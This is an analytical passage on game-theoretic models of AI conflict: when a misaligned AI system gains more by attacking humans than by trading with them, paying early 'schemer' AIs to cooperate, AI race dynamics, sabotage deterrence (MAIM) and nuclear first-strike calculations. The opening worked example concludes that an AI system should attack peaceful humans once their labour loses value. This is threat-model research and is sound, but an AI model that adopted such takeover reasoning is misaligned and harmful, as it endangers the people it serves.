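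Peace in the last row depends on people having something the AI system would lose by attacking them. The usual argument that they will relies on comparative advantage. Even if an AI system is better at every task, it gains by leaving some tasks to people and spending its limited time where its lead is greatest. But when another copy of the system costs almost nothing to run, its time is hardly limited. If a report takes a person ten hours and the system can write it for a dollar, nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour. Trade is still possible at that wage, but the gain is too small to deter an attack.

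Suppose that 1,500 of the AI system's 4,000 in the last row comes from human work. If the value of that work falls below 500, the system gets less than 3,000 from peace. A successful attack would give it 3,000, so it should attack even peaceful humans. The payoff from attacking would probably rise as well, because it is low partly because losing human expertise is assumed to hurt the system. So for purely cognitive work, the limit test reverses the conclusion that trade keeps the peace.

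Cheap reasoning can make physical work more valuable. If machines can design a data centre for nothing but need electricians to build it, the electricians become the scarce input. Salib and Goldstein's argument could therefore hold as long as robots remain expensive or clumsy. Land, power stations and chips would keep their value for longer, but they offer less protection because an attacker can seize them more easily than skilled work that people do willingly.

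People could also pay AI systems directly, regardless of what human work is worth. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating early misaligned systems for helping to make later ones safe, and treats making the human promise credible as the basic difficulty. The price depends on the system's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a system with a 50% chance of taking over. If the system values each additional dollar as much as the last, people would have to offer it more than half of everything. If its satisfaction from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, an offer of less than 400 dollars is enough.

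The result depends on that one percentage point. If the system thought the chance of payment was 49%, no sum would be enough, because even unlimited wealth would satisfy it almost no more than a thousand dollars would. The deal also fails if the system is nearly certain of winning, and it requires developers to have made the system dislike risk even though they failed to give it the right goals.

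Spread over time, the payment is about ten cents a day for each running copy, or roughly 0.1% of what companies charge for the best models in 2026. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, the same payment would exceed the price of the copy's work within three years. Paying a billion copies would cost $100 million a day. Forethought notes that paying one copy would be enough if all the copies cared equally about one another's income, but recommends paying each in case they do not.

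## Races and deterrence when rivals can see each other

A state that fears a rival's growing power can attack early, as in Fearon's model, or try to grow faster itself. If the power comes from a new and dangerous technology, growing faster may mean skipping safety work, and an accident could harm everyone. How much safety work each side skips depends on what it knows about the other. A threat to sabotage the rival's project also depends on what the threatening state can see.

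### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

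A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety work, so if μ is large, skipping it seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same safety level, μ/(e · n), or 1 if that is lower.
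- If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners because they would probably lose otherwise. With two teams, each chooses x/(1 + e), up to 1.
- If every team knows every capability, safety depends on the gap Δ between the best two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) · s if it let the leader win. It gives up if s is at most Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can afford.

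For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information is dangerous because some teams learn from it that they have a reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks than a team that knows nothing, which behaves like an average team. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is possible only if both are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When they also know each other's capabilities, a reckless winner is possible if the two are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

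Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that danger rises with information, but the last row is an exception. In their model, ignorance is always safest, but which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity and μ.

Cheap reasoning could also draw more teams into the race. With e and μ both at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

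### When looking is a choice

This model takes what each team knows as given. Real teams can spy, so the limit test has to let them choose whether to do so. For the second row of the table, suppose that each team knows its own capability and can spend resources to learn the other's.

If neither team looks at the other, each has an expected payoff of 0.33. A team that looks without its rival suspecting can take exactly as much risk as it needs to win, which raises its payoff to 0.50 and lowers the rival's to 0.17. If both look, each gets 0.29. That is more than the 0.17 a team gets when only its rival looks, so a team whose rival looks does better to look too.

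Once looking costs less than an eighth of the value of winning, both teams look. Each is acting sensibly, but both would be better off if neither looked, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 42%. If only one team can look, the chance of disaster stays at 33%, but that team takes most of the gains.

### How surely a small lead wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1's chance of winning is

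1/(1 + exp(−m · (k₁ − k₂)))

where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the earlier model.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge depends on the assumed decisiveness (m). In a simulation with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm, while a state that learns it is far behind still has a good reason to stop taking risks. The reversal may be small, however, because at these values of e and μ the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% with either public or private knowledge.

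Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better reconnaissance might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a close rival had got ahead, so they sped up their own satellite programme.

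In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they understand a technology better and can always see each other's progress. If enmity is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, the shared risk falls when it catches up. In the earlier model, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position. A capable state that is behind may see a crude early version of the technology as its only chance to win, while equal rivals can each hope to win later with a safe version.

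Spying can change the race because a state that looks at a rival's project may also copy it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Copying may calm a desperate laggard, but it may also make a laggard that had no chance of winning dangerous. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

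Nobody has measured how cheap reasoning affects decisiveness (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high in well-understood fields and in the last stages of a project, when effort reliably produces progress. Automated research could also raise it if more computing predictably produced more results. Rivals would then see each other clearly in a race where small leads matter, which is the most dangerous combination in these models. If automated research instead produced many surprise discoveries, m would fall and visibility would reduce the danger.

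### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would not let a rival win such a race. States would disable any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance through AI, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. They would also expect rivals to do the same to them, and so would not make such bids. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

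For this to work, rivals must notice a bid in time and be able to reach it, and protecting the project must be too expensive for the builder. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the builder and the project costs 10. If rivals notice a bid with probability d and can disable a project they have noticed with probability r, the builder goes ahead when

(1 − d · r) · 100 > 10

With d at 90% and r at 80%, the bid succeeds 28% of the time and is well worth making. Sabotage alone deters the builder only if d · r is at least 90%, which requires about 95% for each if the two are equal.

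Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which stops building loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. In the example, an extra penalty of more than 25 for a sabotaged project would deter the builder, but imposing it would probably mean a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the builder goes ahead, because the builder has to spend heavily on protection. Protection that raised the project's cost from 10 to more than 28 would make the project unprofitable only if the protection did not work.

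The watching state also has to decide when to attack. Suppose the rival's dominance would cost it 100 and an attack costs it 10. Since an attack works 80% of the time, it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is really making a bid exceeds 10/(0.8 · 100), or 12.5%. If a bid begins in 2% of years, the quality of the intelligence has these effects:

| Real bids that raise an alarm | Other years with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right | Mistaken attacks per century | Bids missed |
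|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16% | 10 | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 65% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 1% | 38% | 1 | 70% |

In the first row, five attacks in six are mistakes, yet the state attacks after every alarm because it fears its rival's dominance so much. Using cheap reasoning to analyse satellite pictures, purchasing records and intercepted messages could move the state to the second row. This is the best argument that cheap reasoning would stabilise MAIM. In the third row, where the rival also gets better at hiding, the watching state makes few mistaken attacks but misses most bids for dominance.

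In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see enough, because MAIM relies mainly on watching chips, computing and data centres, while progress may come from new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that many separate laboratories are hard to watch, that AI could help a state spread false information about its progress, and that spying can itself cause a crisis. Reasoning cannot hide the heat from a large data centre, but a better algorithm may make a smaller data centre sufficient.

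How much time states would have to respond is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states intervene when AI research becomes fully automated. David Abecassis objects that such research could produce a dominant system within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Faster analysis helps a state monitoring its rival only if its leaders can also decide in time, which takes human attention.

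Cheap reasoning could weaken r, the chance of disabling a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance and cyber defence may make covert sabotage infeasible. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which would be much more dangerous. A state that could have interrupted a rival's training run for a week would have to either bomb a nuclear power or let the run continue.

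Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, and so harder to disable. In the example, if r is halved to 40%, the watching state attacks only when it is at least 25% sure, so it would no longer act on the unreliable alarms in the first row. Mazarr, also of RAND, prefers resilience combined with mutual restraint to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAIM needs projects to stay vulnerable, so states cannot fully pursue both MAIM and resilience.

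Much of this disagreement is about how much the winner of the race would gain. If the watching state would lose 10 instead of 100 from a rival's victory, no alarm would justify an attack in which it would also lose 10. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether China or the United States could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

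*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the winner has an overwhelming lead and concludes that nuclear-style deterrence fails because a state that loses the race has nothing left to retaliate with. If the winner's system runs out of control, the loser suffers the disaster too, so fear of disaster gives a state that is behind little reason to hold back.

The leader might instead try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling games so that a state signals restraint rather than willingness to fight, and the rival then decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. The games include both sunk costs and tied hands. Sunk costs seem to be a weak signal here, because an ambitious state that would gain 10 from finishing the project would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state gaining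 2 would accept, so the rival could not tell them apart. A penalty that falls only on a state that abuses its advantage would distinguish them, but somebody would have to enforce it against the most powerful state in the world. Cheap monitoring could reveal a breach without giving anyone the power to punish it.

### Finding submarines and missile launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A state that might lose its silos and airfields in a surprise attack keeps other missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around, and an attacker has to find nearly all of them at once to prevent retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal mobile launchers.

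*Strategic Preemption* includes a formula for the gain V at which a first strike breaks even:

V = (I + (1 − π) · D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys every weapon that could retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of striking. Suppose the other side has ten submarines at sea, D is 100 and I is 1.

| Chance of finding and sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all ten | Gain needed for a first strike |
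|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 103,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 190 |
| 99% | 90% | 12 |

Retaliation remains a strong deterrent even if the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each submarine. It weakens quickly only when the attacker is nearly certain to find each one. These figures assume that the ten searches are independent. A single new method that revealed every submarine would be much more dangerous than ten separate improvements, for the same reason that a shared fault is dangerous in layered defences.

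Cheap reasoning makes it easier to analyse sensor data, but it does not extend the sensors' coverage. Suppose each submarine in a fleet of ten independently has a 20% chance of leaving a usable trace in an attacker's sensor data at a given moment. Even with perfect analysis, the chance of sinking all ten would be at most about one in ten million. Water absorbs light and radio waves and distorts sound, so better coverage requires more ships, drones and hydrophones. Better analysis can still help if the existing data contains traces that nobody has managed to separate from the noise.

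Mobile launchers are more exposed, because satellites can photograph them. Suppose a satellite passes every hour, analysts need three hours to find a launcher in the pictures, and the launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour. The latest known location can then be up to four hours old, so the launcher could be 200 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. Instant analysis cuts the distance to 50 kilometres and the area to about 7,900 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the original. Reducing the area further takes more satellites, and the launcher keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight.

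Experts disagree about whether AI will give more help to those who hide or those who search. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI to make forces increasingly difficult to hide because it can process large amounts of information. Camouflage, deception and decoys would then become more valuable. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search, or more, and calls the usual expectation that it will favor searchers wishful thinking. A RAND report, described on the MIT Security Studies Program's page *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests and notes that research on how AI will change warfare is still early.

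However much reasoning a rival can do, a country hiding its weapons keeps one advantage, because it needs only a few to survive in order to retaliate. If ten launchers have 90 convincing decoys, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to destroy 100 targets. AI can help design decoys as well as detect them, so analysis alone does not determine the outcome. But a government cannot easily test whether its submarines are still hidden, because a rival that could find them would keep this secret. If the government came to believe, even wrongly, that its submarines could be found, it could put its missiles on higher alert or launch early in a crisis.

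### When easier attack leaves states better off

If states could no longer hide their forces, attacking would become easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, disputes the assumption of most writers on international relations that any such shift is bad. In its model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes the loser's resources and no longer needs an army. As attacking gets easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises.

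Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year. If defence is strong, spending 5 on arms may be enough to deter an attack, leaving each state with 95. If attacking gets easier, deterring an attack might take 40, leaving each with 60. If it gets easier still, deterrence fails and they fight a short war. The winner then has both incomes, 200 a year, less perhaps 20 a year for the cost of the war. If each state is equally likely to win, its expected income before the war is 90 a year.

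Bressler and colleagues find two reasons for the rise. When the attacker has a large advantage, a slightly bigger army matters less than striking first, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner. The worst case is an intermediate advantage, where peace requires huge armies and any war is long. Japan's century of civil war ended when new weapons and organisation let three warlords conquer the country, and two and a half centuries of peace followed.

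The average of 90 includes a 50% chance of getting nothing, because the model treats the loser as eliminated. The model also assumes that the winner's rule is worth having and that war harms nobody else. Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution, noting that states are best off when defence is strong and that voluntary union is better than conquest. Leaders have also often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter, as when Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia in 1914 and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

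Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making even a certain victory too expensive. Let c be the yearly cost of a war, v the value of the disputed issues, l the value of the other state's territory, a the spending on arms and δ the weight on next year's income, with each state's total resources set at 1. Nobody attacks, however easy attacking is, if

c > v/2 + δ · (l + a)

With v at 0.4, l at 0.3, a at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, this holds if a war would destroy more than 65% of the winner's resources. Retaliation by surviving submarines would destroy at least that much. If machines could find those submarines, c could fall below 65%, and the ease of attacking would matter again.

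Whether a shift towards offence is bad therefore depends on the starting point and on whether one measures average welfare or the likelihood of war. If two states are safe behind strong defences or hidden missiles, the shift is bad by any measure because it leads to higher arms spending or war. If they already spend heavily on arms to keep the peace, it can raise average welfare while making war more likely. A finding that AI favours the attacker does not establish which case applies.
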